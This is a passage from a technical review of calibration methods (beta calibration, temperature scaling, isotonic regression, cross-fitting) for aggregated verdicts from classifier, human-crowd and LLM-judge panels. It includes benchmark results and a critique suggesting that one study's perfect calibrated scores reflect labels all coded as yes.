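Splitting 200 labelled cases three ways leaves few for training the classifier, fitting the map and testing. Kull and colleagues used an inner three-fold scheme, which goes back to Platt's original paper on calibration. They kept the test cases separate and divided the training cases into three folds. They trained the classifier on two folds and fitted the map on the third, then repeated this with each of the other folds held out. This gave three classifiers, each with its own map, and they averaged the three corrected probabilities for each test case.

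The underconfidence that comes from averaging calibrated forecasts should be small here, because the three classifiers share much of their training data and give similar answers.

Cross-fitting uses the labels more fully and ends with a single map. For a panel it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled cases into five folds.
2. For each fold, estimate the judges' accuracies on the other four and compute the aggregates for the cases in the fold.
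3. Fit one map to the aggregates from all five folds.
4. Re-estimate the accuracies on all the cases, and use them with the map from step 3 on new cases.

Every case helps set the weights and fit the map, but no aggregate in step 3 depends on its own label. In the experiment with decision trees, five-fold cross-fitting gave a log loss of 0.60, against 0.62 for the half-and-half split, and raised accuracy from 68% to 70%. The difference in log loss is smaller than its variation between random seeds, so the main gain comes from keeping each case's label out of its own aggregate, which both methods do.

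Measuring the result still requires cases from outside the loop, or an outer loop that repeats all four steps with a different part of the data held out each time. The outer-loop score describes the procedure, not any particular map. Similarly, the guarantee for cross-fitted estimates in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* doesn't cover a single map made by combining the maps from separate folds. The division into folds also adds noise. Khan and Misri found that the best of their four group-by-group methods on one division was not the best on average over ten.

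### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

The regression fails if any aggregate is exactly 0 or 1. The usual fix is to clip the probabilities, as Li does, so that they stay slightly away from 0 and 1. The fitted constants depend on the clipping limit, so they are usable only with the limit that produced them. Khan and Misri fitted a temperature to probabilities that their log had rounded to zero, and got 4.20 when they replaced the zeros with a billionth, 2.84 with a millionth and 2.25 with 0.00005. The calibration error hardly changed.

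Clipping works poorly for vote shares because a clipped unanimous vote has log-odds of 6.9, while a 4–1 vote has only 1.39. An alternative is to smooth the share by adding half a vote to each side, so that k yes votes out of n become (k + ½)/(n + 1). A unanimous vote of five then becomes 92%, and a 4–1 vote becomes 75%.

The table shows the results of applying each version's best beta map to the earlier panel in which each judge adopts a common opinion half the time.

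| Vote | Clipped share, corrected | Smoothed share, corrected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| 4–1 | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| 3–2 | 54% | 58% | 56% |

The map fitted to the clipped shares has to flatten all the other scores to get the unanimous votes roughly right. The smoothed shares happen to need almost no correction on this panel, but they suit a beta map better in general because smoothing keeps unanimous votes closer to the other scores.

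### How many labelled cases

If the right map is in the family, fitting k constants on n cases gives an expected log loss on new cases about k/(2n) higher than the right map's. For three constants and 100 cases the difference is 0.015, about the same as from being 9 points off on events that happen half the time. The five copies lose 0.674 to miscalibration, so a fit on even 20 cases would help. A three-constant fit on 100 cases would, on average, worsen an aggregate that loses only 0.01 to miscalibration.

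Khan and Misri measured how many labelled cases each map needed per group to remove at least 35% of the calibration error. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling on log-odds 20, binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. They didn't test beta calibration, which has three constants and so probably needs slightly more cases than Platt scaling. Platt scaling, which has one more constant than temperature scaling, was ahead of it from 40 cases per group, and with 320 its ECE was 0.046 against 0.078. All the items and labels came from language models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to human labels.

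Kull and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on 41 data sets. For all seven classifiers they tried, isotonic regression's rank on log loss improved with data set size, though only very weakly for some. Beta calibration's rank had no consistent relation to size.

Held-out cases provide less information when they share errors. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) fitted maps for models that label every pixel of an image. Results were stable with around 50 images, but with only a few, the more flexible maps sometimes got worse. Each image has many pixels, but they share errors. Ten questions about one document similarly provide less information than ten separate cases, and they should all go into the same part of the split.

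Class imbalance also reduces the information in the held-out data. If only 20 of 1,000 cases are yes, the standard error of c is about 1/√20, or 0.22, so the corrected odds of every case could easily be off by a quarter. Collecting extra yes cases helps, but c then reflects the base rate of the enlarged split. The analyst has to shift c by the difference in log-odds between that base rate and the one in actual use, but can leave a and b unchanged.

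### Penalties that pull the map towards no change

With few cases, a penalty on large corrections can steady the fit. Li adds this term to the log loss, written here with the minus-sign version of the formula:

λ × [½(|a−1| + |b−1| + |c|) + ½((a−1)² + (b−1)² + c²)]

The term is zero when the map leaves probabilities unchanged, and λ sets its strength. Li uses λ = 0.01. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) explains a similar penalty as a Bayesian prior belief that a well-trained network needs little correction.

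That belief doesn't fit a panel of judges who repeat one another. If the program averages the log loss over cases, λ = 0.01 moves the hand-worked answer from 68% to 69%, which is harmless. With λ = 0.1 the answer is 74%, and with λ = 1 it is 98%, which undoes nearly all of the correction. If the program sums the losses of the 100 cases, the same λ gives a penalty 100 times weaker relative to the loss. It is safest to choose λ by cross-fitting, or to centre the penalty on the slope that suited an earlier, similar panel.

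### Which answer counts as yes

Many panels decide which of two responses is better. The aggregate is then the probability that the first response is better, and the label is 1 if it is. Data sets often store the better response first in every pair, so every label is 1. The regression can then reach a log loss of almost zero by making c very large, whatever probabilities the judges gave. Accuracy on the evaluation split is 100% because its pairs are ordered the same way, but on new pairs the map always predicts that the first response is better.

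This can be hard to notice because a near-perfect score looks like success. Li's study may be an example, since its accuracy rises from about 70% to 100% after calibration. If only 80% of the labels are 1, c learns odds of 4 to 1 in favour of whatever is stored first.

One remedy is to flip a coin for each pair and, on tails, swap the two responses, which turns s into 1−s and reverses the label. Another is to impose a = b and c = 0, which reduces the map to temperature scaling, with one constant to estimate. Swapping the responses turns a map with constants (a, b, c) into one with (b, a, −c), and if the order means nothing, these two maps must be the same. The exception is a panel that saw the responses in a fixed order and favours the one it saw first. The analyst should then define "first" by the order the judges saw, and c measures a real bias.

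### Testing whether the aggregate needs correcting

A fitted map always changes the probabilities a little, even if the aggregate was already calibrated. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) reports small changes of this kind in a simulation where the forecasts needed no correction. Kull and colleagues offer a test of whether the changes are larger than chance would produce.

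The test measures the area A between the fitted map and the diagonal, which is the average size of the correction over all raw scores from 0 to 1. To find how large A gets by chance, Kull and colleagues took n evenly spaced probabilities, simulated an outcome for each using that probability, fitted a map and recorded the area. They repeated this a million times. The areas closely follow a gamma distribution with shape 4.84 and scale 1/√(91n). The p-value is the share of that distribution above the observed A.

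For a calibrated aggregate and 100 cases, the area between the fitted map and the diagonal averages 0.051, and 5% of areas exceed about 0.094. With 1,000 cases, the average is 0.016 and 5% of areas exceed about 0.030. The map for the five copies, with a = b = 0.178, has an area of 0.19, so its p-value on 100 cases is far below 0.001.

Kull and colleagues then checked whether the p-value predicts a benefit from beta calibration. Among classifiers with a p-value above 0.135, it lowered the log loss for only slightly more than half. Below 0.135, the share that improved rose as the p-value fell.

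The test can miss overconfidence in panels because it assumes evenly spread scores and weights every part of the range equally. Suppose a panel always gives 98.6% or 1.4% and is wrong in 8 of 100 cases. A calibrated panel would make at least 8 errors in about one of every 10,000 such samples. But the fitted map, with a = 0.58, has an area of only 0.078 and a p-value of about 0.12, so the test does not reject calibration.

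A likelihood-ratio test uses the actual scores and avoids this problem. The test statistic is 2n times the drop in average log loss on the calibration split, and it is compared with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each fitted constant. Here the log loss falls from 0.353 to 0.279, which gives a statistic of 14.9 and a p-value of about 0.0001.

### Software and questions with several answers

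Kull and colleagues distribute betacal, a package for Python and R that fits the map with all three constants or in either of two reduced versions, one with a = b and one that keeps 50% at 50%. In R, the function documented in tidymodels' *Uses a Beta calibration model to calculate new probabilities* calls betacal and has a setting for leaving out the shift.

For questions with more than two answers, that function fits one map per answer, treating that answer as yes and all the others as no, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. According to the documentation, this rescaling may harm calibration. For example, corrected probabilities of 70%, 30% and 20% add up to 120%, so the rescaling turns a well-calibrated 70% into 58%. Dirichlet calibration, a later method, extends the beta map to several answers directly.

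## Experiments on classifiers and human crowds

Most of the evidence on beta calibration comes from single classifiers rather than panels. But boosting and naive Bayes work much like panels and tend to be overconfident, so they are a reasonable test of beta calibration. The one large study of human crowds used temperature scaling instead.

### The first test, on 41 data sets

Kull and colleagues used 41 public data sets with between 96 and 101,500 cases (median 958). If a data set had more than two classes, they treated the largest class as "yes" and all the others as "no". On each data set they trained seven classifiers: naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network and two versions of boosting. They compared four treatments of each classifier's probabilities: no correction, beta calibration, isotonic regression, and Platt's original method,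 which works on the raw score instead of its log-odds.

They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, giving 50 runs per data set, and scored the results by log loss and Brier score. They ranked the four treatments from 1 (best) to 4 on each data set and averaged the ranks.

The contrast is largest for the original version of boosting, with 200 one-question decision trees as its voters. On log loss, beta calibration had an average rank of 1.27, compared with 2.41 for Platt's original method, 3.12 for isotonic regression and 3.20 for no correction. Beta calibration came first on 32 of the 41 data sets and was worse than no correction on only one, by less than 0.001. Platt's original method was worse than no correction on 14 data sets, and isotonic regression was worse than no correction on 18.

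| Data set | Cases | No correction | Beta | Isotonic | Platt's original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 208 | 0.941 | 0.404 | 0.486 | 0.440 |
| Breast cancer (wdbc) | 569 | 0.256 | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.107 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.511 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.506 |
| Landsat satellite | 6,435 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.053 |

On the sonar data, the raw probabilities had a log loss of 0.941, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. The five judges who repeat one opinion had the same problem. On the satellite data, the raw probabilities needed almost no correction, and Platt's original method made them worse because it cannot leave good probabilities unchanged.

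Average ranks exaggerate the differences, since a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.5. Across the 41 data sets, beta calibration lowered the log loss of boosting by a median of 0.020 compared with no correction and 0.005 compared with Platt's original method. The four gains above 0.4 all came from data sets with at most 360 cases. With so few cases, 200 voters can fit the training data almost perfectly, which probably explains why boosting was so overconfident there.

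### Where beta calibration only tied

Beta calibration had a significantly better log loss than all three alternatives for four of the seven classifiers: naive Bayes, the original version of boosting, logistic regression and the neural network. On the Brier score, it beat Platt's original method for the same four but did about as well as isotonic regression. For the support vector machine and the other version of boosting, it did about as well as Platt's original method. No method was significantly better than beta calibration for any classifier.

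Beta calibration ties with Platt's original method on the support vector machine and the second version of boosting because both classifiers pull probabilities towards 50%, and Platt's method can produce the S-shaped map that such underconfident scores need. It cannot produce the opposite shape, which overconfident scores need, so beta calibration clearly wins on the four classifiers that push probabilities towards 0 and 1. The second version of boosting, from the software library scikit-learn, divides the summed votes by their total weight, so the two versions differ roughly as the independent-votes rule differs from the vote share.

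So the advantage over Platt's original method is largest for the kind of miscalibration that judges with shared errors produce. It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from the third constant. Kull and colleagues also tested the two reduced versions of the map. For every classifier and both scores, the full version was either the best parametric map or not significantly worse than the best. The version with a = b, which is Platt scaling on log-odds, may still have done nearly as well in some cases.

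### Naive Bayes on patient records

A naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no inputs applies the independent-votes rule to measurements. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* builds such classifiers for three sets of patient records, using a cut-off to turn each measurement into a vote. In the diabetes data, the cut-off for glucose is 127 mg/dL, and 62% of the patients above it had diabetes, compared with 19% of the others.

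The researchers measured overconfidence by the calibration slope, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the log-odds of the outcome from the log-odds of the classifier's probability. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. The five copies have a slope of 0.2.

| Data set | Patients | Measurements | Slope, raw | Slope, corrected | Brier score, raw | Brier score, corrected |
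|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.182 | 0.172 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Heart disease | 918 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.117 | 0.108 |

The breast cancer classifier was about as overconfident as a rule that counts all its evidence six times. Its 30 measurements are the mean, standard error and worst value of ten properties of cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter and area. Measurements like these are almost as redundant as the five judges.

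Before correction, the breast cancer classifier predicted an average risk of 36.8%, close to the 37.3% of patients who had cancer. The miscalibration did not show in the average because probabilities that were too high for some patients cancelled out those that were too low for others.

Beta calibration improved the slope and the Brier score in all three data sets. The Brier score fell by only 0.008 to 0.010, but it penalizes extreme errors mildly, and the researchers did not report log loss. The corrected probabilities were still somewhat overconfident, with slopes of 0.83 and 0.84 for two of the diseases. This is probably because the researchers fitted each map to predictions for the same patients they had trained the classifier on, and a classifier looks better on those patients than on new ones. They tested no other map, so the study is evidence that beta calibration works on naive Bayes,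 but not that it works better than temperature scaling.

### Larger benchmarks, and where beta calibration loses

Kull and colleagues tested their own method, so comparisons by other researchers are important. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five corrections to 21 classifiers on 30 yes-or-no tasks from TabArena, a curated collection of real data tables from fields such as finance and healthcare.

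Beta calibration improved log loss more often than any other correction, in 67.1% of cases. Venn–Abers prediction improved it in 63.2% and Platt scaling in 49.8%. Venn–Abers had the largest average reduction in log loss, at 14.2%, followed by beta calibration at 13.7% and Platt scaling at 9.8%. Isotonic regression made log loss slightly worse on average. Venn–Abers and beta calibration also reduced the Brier score the most, by 4.1% and 3.9% on average.

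Venn–Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for every new case, once as if the answer were yes and once as if it were no, then combines the two results. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that it caused fewer extreme failures than beta calibration. But it increased prediction time by about 140% on average, while beta calibration left it practically unchanged.

The effect of correction varied widely between classifiers. Corrections generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple older method, and generally hurt CatBoost, a modern boosting program. CatBoost and two other strong classifiers, TabICL and the Explainable Boosting Machine, had better log-loss ranks without correction. The maps may not be the only reason, because Manokhin and Grønhaug trained the corrected classifiers on less data to set aside cases for calibration. They point out that their design can't separate the effect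 of the maps from the effect of the smaller training sets. A panel of ready-made judges avoids this problem because there is no classifier to retrain, although any labels used to fit the map are no longer available for estimating the judges' accuracies.

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues compared corrections by win rate, the share of comparisons with other methods that a method wins. In one group of tests, which used classical classifiers on data tables, the best corrections won about 60% of the time and leaving the probabilities uncorrected won about 50%, so no method helped consistently. The three best were beta calibration, quadratic scaling and a method based on smooth curves called splines. Platt's original method and the binning methods made the probabilities worse.

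In 13 experiments with neural networks that classify images, however, leaving the probabilities alone won less than 20% of the comparisons, and the best method won more than 80%. Averaged over all three groups of yes-or-no tests, the top methods were quadratic scaling (the team's own proposal), Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration. The strong result for Platt scaling on log-odds suggests that much of beta calibration's lead over Platt's original method comes from working on the log-odds scale.

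For a panel, the choice among these three maps probably matters less than how miscalibrated the raw aggregate is. Calibration often improves a strong modern classifier only a little. It helps much more when a rule that assumes independent votes is applied to judges who share errors, so in that respect such a panel is more like the breast cancer classifier than CatBoost.

All these experiments split their data at random, so the maps were tested on new cases from the same source as the cases used to fit them. TabArena even excludes tables whose cases come from changing conditions. The results therefore don't show how well a map works when the subject or the base rate changes. Khan and Misri's test on data from a new source is a better guide to that.

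### A simulation with known probabilities

On real data nobody knows the true probability of each case, so a benchmark can show which map has the lower loss but not where on the scale it goes wrong. In a University of Tartu master's thesis, *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification*, Aavola (2025) avoided this problem by simulating data with known true probabilities. Aavola drew five curves that relate the raw score to the true probability and simulated 100 data sets of 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes from each curve. Aavola then applied five methods to each of the 500 data sets: beta calibration, Platt's original method, isotonic regression, binning with 15 equal bins, and a simplified form of Venn–Abers.

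Beta calibration was almost perfect on the "Smooth" curve, as expected, because that curve's formula is very nearly a beta map with a = b = 3 and c = 0. On the other curves, the fitted map was wrong by up to about 20 percentage points at some scores, even after averaging over the 100 repetitions. One of these curves has three flat stretches, near 2%, 50% and 98%. A beta map can't follow flat stretches with sharp corners, so it cut across them. Two others are irregular staircases, and the last rises abruptly in the middle.

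Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers kept their average errors to about 3 points or less on every curve. The worst average errors were about 17 points for binning and 22 for Platt's original method.

The 100 beta maps for each curve were nearly identical, so the errors came from the shape of the map, not from noise, and more labelled cases would not have reduced them. A panel could produce a flat stretch if, for example, the judges were only guessing on most of the questions with middling aggregates.

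These results seem to contradict those of Kull and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression generally had worse log loss than beta calibration. The amount of data explains much of the difference. Aavola gave every method 10,000 labelled cases, while a data set of median size in the 2017 experiments left only about 255 for fitting each map, too few for isotonic regression to separate real steps from chance. A panel's owner with a few hundred labelled questions is closer to the 2017 experiments. An owner with 10,000 could sensibly fit both maps and compare them on separate cases.

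### Human crowds

Singer and colleagues collected 39 data sets with reference answers, in which people had labelled images, the sentiment of texts, toxic comments and similar material. For each data set, they computed vote shares, Dawid–Skene estimates and several other aggregates, including GLAD and CrowdFM. GLAD is related to Dawid–Skene but also estimates each item's difficulty, and CrowdFM is a neural network pretrained on artificial crowds.

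GLAD, CrowdFM and Dawid–Skene were overconfident, while the vote shares were underconfident. The average ECE was between 12 and 14 percentage points for all of them, so the size of the error alone would not have revealed this difference.

The team then fitted a temperature to each aggregate on separate labelled items from the same data set. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points. It includes Wawa, the weighted vote share, and a mixture described below.

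| Aggregate | Raw | After temperature scaling | After mixing and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 11.98 | 10.64 | 8.48 |
| Wawa | 10.67 | 10.45 | 8.24 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.58 | 5.88 | 7.17 |
| GLAD | 13.69 | 6.06 | 6.27 |
| CrowdFM | 12.50 | 4.26 | 4.62 |

A single constant removed more than half of the error of the three overconfident methods, as expected if shared errors had inflated the log-odds by a roughly constant factor.

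Temperature scaling did little for the vote shares, probably because split and unanimous votes need opposite corrections and no temperature can change a share of 100%. The log loss also penalizes wrong unanimous votes so heavily that a few of them can push the fitted temperature in the wrong direction for all the split votes.

Beta calibration would have the same difficulty unless someone smoothed the vote shares first. Singer and colleagues tested only one correction, temperature scaling, which they list as a limitation, so their results aren't direct evidence about beta calibration. Since temperature scaling is a special case of beta calibration on yes-or-no questions, beta calibration with enough labelled cases should at least match it on log loss. Whether the two extra constants would help depends on whether crowds are more overconfident about one answer than the other, which the study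 didn't measure.

### How much data the crowd provides

The results also depend on the size of the data set. Six of the 39 data sets have at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item. On those six, the raw ECE of Dawid–Skene was only 5.44 points, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.64. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of vote shares from 12.31 to 4.49.

If shared errors were the only cause of Dawid–Skene's overconfidence, more labels per item should make it worse, because the model counts each repeated error as independent evidence. The lower figure suggests that some of the overconfidence also comes from poor estimates of the error rates. Someone who has labelled only three items and agreed with the majority each time can get an estimated accuracy close to 100%, and therefore a very large weight. However, there are only six data sets, and their questions may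 also be easier.

Small data sets also make the corrected results look worse than they are, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate the measured ECE. The published averages imply that Dawid–Skene's ECE after temperature scaling was about 7.6 points on the 18 data sets with fewer than 1,000 items, compared with 4.4 on the other 21. Some of that remaining error is probably measurement noise.

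### Mixing aggregates that err in opposite directions

Vote shares are underconfident and Dawid–Skene is overconfident, so Singer and colleagues tried averaging them before fitting the temperature. Their mixture, which they call a soup, is the plain average of the vote share, the Dawid–Skene probability and the aggregate they want to correct. For the four-to-one vote in the first section, the vote share was 80% and the Dawid–Skene probability was 98%. If the vote share is also the aggregate they want to correct, it counts twice, so the mixture is (80 + 98 + 80)/3 = 86%.

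Unlike a calibration map, the mixture can separate two panels with the same vote share, because the Dawid–Skene probability depends on who dissented.

Mixing reduced the ECE of vote shares from 10.64 to 8.48 points, and to 1.92 on the six large data sets with many labels per item. It made Dawid–Skene, GLAD and CrowdFM slightly worse than temperature scaling alone. CrowdFM with only temperature scaling had the lowest average ECE over all 39 data sets, at 4.26 points. On this evidence, mixing is useful mainly for people who have already decided to use vote shares. The team offers no theoretical guarantee for the method and says it doesn't always help.

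They used macro-F1, a measure of correctness that gives each class equal weight, to check that mixing did not harm the verdicts. On the human data sets, macro-F1 after mixing was as good as or better than before. They did not report log loss or the Brier score, so the results include no measure that combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart.

### The same questions put to AI models

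One of the 39 data sets, RTE, contains 800 pairs of short texts, and the task is to decide whether the second text follows from the first. Ten people from a pool of 164 had judged each pair. Singer and colleagues gave the same pairs to eleven language models: ten small open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano.

The vote share had an ECE of 16.9 points for the people and about 2 points for the models. Dawid–Skene was overconfident with both crowds, by 6.8 points for the people and about 9 for the models.

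The models' vote share may have been so much better calibrated because the models were more accurate than the people, or because the models shared more of their errors. The study can't show which, because it didn't measure how often the models were wrong together.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the Dawid–Skene aggregate of the models' votes from 9.15 to 2.03 points, but raised that of the vote share from 1.98 to 11.86. Unanimous wrong votes could explain the increase too, if lowering their confidence took a temperature so high that it pulled the probabilities for all split votes towards 50%. The log loss could then have improved overall even though the ECE rose.

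The other AI test used 265 four-option multiple-choice questions on clinical knowledge. The paper's main table has a row for an unnamed AI crowd, probably this one. In that row, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 9.24 to 5.88 points for the vote share and from 17.13 to 12.02 for Dawid–Skene. Mixing reduced the ECE for Dawid–Skene further, to 7.31.

Singer and colleagues tested only two data sets and mostly small models, and they say their conclusions about AI crowds are limited. The RTE result is still a warning for anyone who fits a map to vote shares. The correction made an already good raw vote share much worse, and only a comparison on separate labelled cases could have revealed that.

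## Experiments on panels of AI models

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such judges as a cheap, scalable alternative to human evaluation, but notes that they pass some incorrect answers and reject some correct ones.

A single judge can do badly even if its scores look reasonable. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and picked the highest-scoring one. This achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have made over a random pick, partly because GPT-5 tied two responses in 67% of comparisons. Judges can also be inconsistent. Li reports that when the order of two responses was swapped, OpenAI's o1-preview gave the same verdict 85% of the time, and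 a small model called JudgeLM-7B only 40%.

People use panels in the hope that different judges make different mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues describe panels as a proposed remedy for the bias of any single judge. Lee, Kim and colleagues point out in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* that judges differ in price and reliability, so anyone with a fixed budget has to decide which judges to ask about which cases.

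### Good verdicts with a high log loss

Li's 2026 study is the most detailed test of beta calibration on AI panels. It uses four benchmarks of response pairs in which one response is known to be better: JudgeBench (350 pairs, 38 judges), RewardBench (2,985 pairs, 104 judges), RewardBench 2 (1,865 pairs, 174 judges) and LLMBar (419 pairs, 53 judges). Some judges are language models that read both responses and name the better one, and others are reward models that give each response a numerical score.

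Li split each benchmark in half at random 100 times, using one half to estimate the judges' accuracies and fit the calibration map, and the other to measure the result. The table gives the results on two benchmarks before any correction.

| Aggregate | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench log loss | JudgeBench Brier score | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss | RewardBench Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
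| Vote share | 70.4% | 0.568 | 0.193 | 90.2% | 0.348 | 0.099 |
| Independent-votes rule | 73.9% | 1.224 | 0.229 | 93.6% | 0.411 | 0.062 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.9% | 1.682 | 0.278 | 92.7% | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Independent-votes rule, three most accurate judges | 80.3% | 0.501 | 0.148 | 95.7% | 0.200 | 0.040 |

On JudgeBench, the independent-votes rule is more accurate than the vote share but has twice the log loss, so choosing between them by accuracy alone would select the one with much worse probabilities. The rule's log loss of 1.224 is much worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%, and close to the 1.285 of the five judges who repeat one opinion.

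Li also reports that the rule was at least 90% confident on 87% of the JudgeBench pairs, but was right on only 77.7% of those. These figures and the overall accuracy imply that it was right about half the time on the remaining 13%, so its confidence carries some information. But it was confident and wrong on about 19% of all pairs, and its log loss of 1.224 implies that it typically gave the wrong response a probability of about 99.5% in those cases.

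Adding judges made the probabilities worse. With the three most accurate judges, the log loss on JudgeBench was 0.501. It rose to 0.589 with five judges, 0.801 with ten and 1.224 with all 38. If the judges had erred independently and the rule had used their true accuracies, adding judges could only have lowered the log loss. Accuracy also fell, from 80.3% with three judges to 73.9% with all 38, so the weaker judges outvoted the better ones on some pairs.

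### Why weak judges might still help

The usual response to such results is to keep only the best judges. Li argues that one should keep all of them and correct the aggregate, and supports this with a short proof for log loss:

1. The lowest log loss that anyone can achieve from the votes of a group of judges S is the average entropy of the answer given those votes, H(Y | votes of S).
2. With a larger group T that contains S, the lowest log loss is H(Y | votes of T).
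3. The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the extra votes, given the votes already known. Mutual information is never negative.

Adding judges never raises the best achievable log loss, and lowers it unless the extra votes add no new information about the answer. A similar argument holds for the Brier score. Li states the result for independent judges, but the proof doesn't need independence, because a forecaster who knows the correct probability for every pattern of votes can always ignore a useless judge.

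That forecaster is an ideal. In practice, an analyst adds up the votes and then applies a map to the total, and extra judges can make the result worse. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, and six others are right 60% of the time but always vote alike. The independent-votes rule gives the good judge a weight of 2.20 and the other six a combined weight of 2.43, so the six outvote the good judge whenever they disagree.

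| Good judge | Six copies | Independent-votes rule | Correct probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99% | 93% |
| Yes | No | 44% | 86% |
| No | Yes | 56% | 14% |
| No | No | 1% | 7% |

A map that never falls as the raw score rises can't turn 44% into 86% and 56% into 14%. At best, it gives both cases 50%, for a log loss of 0.437. The good judge alone, with a stated confidence of 90%, has a log loss of 0.325. Perfect use of all seven votes would give 0.318, so the theorem holds, but that is only 0.007 better than the good judge alone, while the recalibrated aggregate is at least 0.112 worse.

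Learning the correct probability for every vote pattern takes many labelled cases, since seven judges can produce 128 patterns. Zhu and colleagues compared a full table of patterns with methods that give each judge a weight or a reliability, using seven judges, four benchmarks and five label budgets. The simpler methods had a lower mean squared error in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of them. The table had the lower error on artificial data in which the answer depended on a six-way interaction, but only when there were enough labels to cover the patterns, which reduced its error from 0.224 to 0.061. The weighting methods used isotonic or logistic regression for the final correction, not beta calibration.

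### The results after beta calibration

Li finds that beta calibration lowers the full panel's log loss on JudgeBench from 1.22 to about 0.016. The calibrated log loss is about 0.006 on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and about 0.012 on LLMBar. After calibration, the full panel has a lower log loss than the three or five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for example, the top five have a log loss of 0.013, about twice that of the full panel. On JudgeBench, the full panel also does better than a smaller panel with one judge from each of nine model families, with a log loss of 0.016 compared with 0.019. Li recommends starting with all the judges and fitting a lightly penalised beta map.

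These results are very probably an artefact of how Li coded the labels. If they were real, they would be the strongest results for beta calibration in the literature. The first sign of a problem is that accuracy on JudgeBench rises from 74% to 100%. Applying beta calibration to the plain vote share also raises accuracy to 100%, from 70.4%.

An increasing map changes verdicts only by moving the cut-off between yes and no. It can therefore reach 100% accuracy only if some cut-off separates the two answers perfectly or if nearly all the labels are the same. Otherwise, an aggregate that is wrong on 26% of pairs has a log loss of at least about 0.36, more than 20 times what Li reports.

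Several of Li's other numbers point to identical labels:

- Every corrected probability for the full JudgeBench panel is above 80%. The corrected aggregate therefore says yes to every pair, and it is right about all of them, so every label must be yes. If a cut-off had separated a mixture of yes and no labels, many of the corrected probabilities would be close to zero.
- In the reliability diagram of the uncorrected independent-votes rule, the largest gap in a bin is 0.99. That requires a bin where the stated probability is about 1% and practically every answer is yes, or the reverse. With mixed labels, most of the confident noes would have been correct, and the gap near 1% would be about 0.2.
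- If every label is yes, the observed frequency in every bin is 100%, and the ECE of a rule whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1 is about equal to its error rate. On JudgeBench, the rule has an error rate of 26.1% and an ECE of 0.261. On RewardBench, the figures are 6.4% and 0.065.
- Isotonic regression and beta calibration without a penalty have a log loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. This is the score for saying 99.9%, the highest probability Li allows, and being right every time. Li blames these scores on memorising the calibration split, but a memorised map should do badly on the evaluation split.
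- In one experiment, Platt scaling on log-odds left the full panel's log loss at its uncorrected value for every number of labels. Temperature scaling is a special case of this map and more than halved the log loss on JudgeBench, so a working fit should have done at least as well. Common logistic regression software stops with an error when all labels are the same, and a program that then returned the original scores would produce exactly this result.
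- With only 30 labelled cases, beta calibration reached a log loss of 0.006 on RewardBench 2. Fitting three constants on 30 cases normally costs about 0.05 in log loss, but if every label is yes, there is almost nothing to learn.

Li's description of the method suggests how this could have happened. For the judges added to the benchmarks, Li randomised which response came first and scored a verdict as correct if it matched the better response. If each verdict was then recorded as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the true answer would be 1 for every pair. Randomising the order wouldn't prevent this, because the recoding comes afterwards.

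Suppose this error is made with the five judges who repeat one opinion, so that every answer is coded as yes. The panel's raw aggregate is then 98.6% on the 70% of cases it gets right and 1.4% on the others. Fitting Li's map with the penalty gives a = −0.87, b = 1.33 and c = 0.25. This map turns 98.6% into 99.7% and 1.4% into 98%, and gives at least 85% for every raw score. The measured accuracy is 100% and the log loss is 0.008, although the panel is still right only 70% of the time.

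This closely resembles Li's corrected JudgeBench aggregate, where no probability is under 80%, the largest gap in a bin is 0.15 and the log loss is 0.016. The negative value of a would also explain why Li's corrected scores rank the cases slightly differently from the raw scores (rank correlation 0.94).

As a sanity check, Li replaced the true labels with random ones and got a log loss of 0.70 to 0.75, about the same as guessing. This shows that the map can't predict random labels. The check can't detect a coding error, however, because random labels mix yes and no, which removes the error.

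### How to settle the question

The conclusion about the labels is inferred from published tables. Li's paper doesn't link to code, and Zhu and colleagues cite its result without rerunning it. Anyone with the data could check it by counting the labels that are 1.

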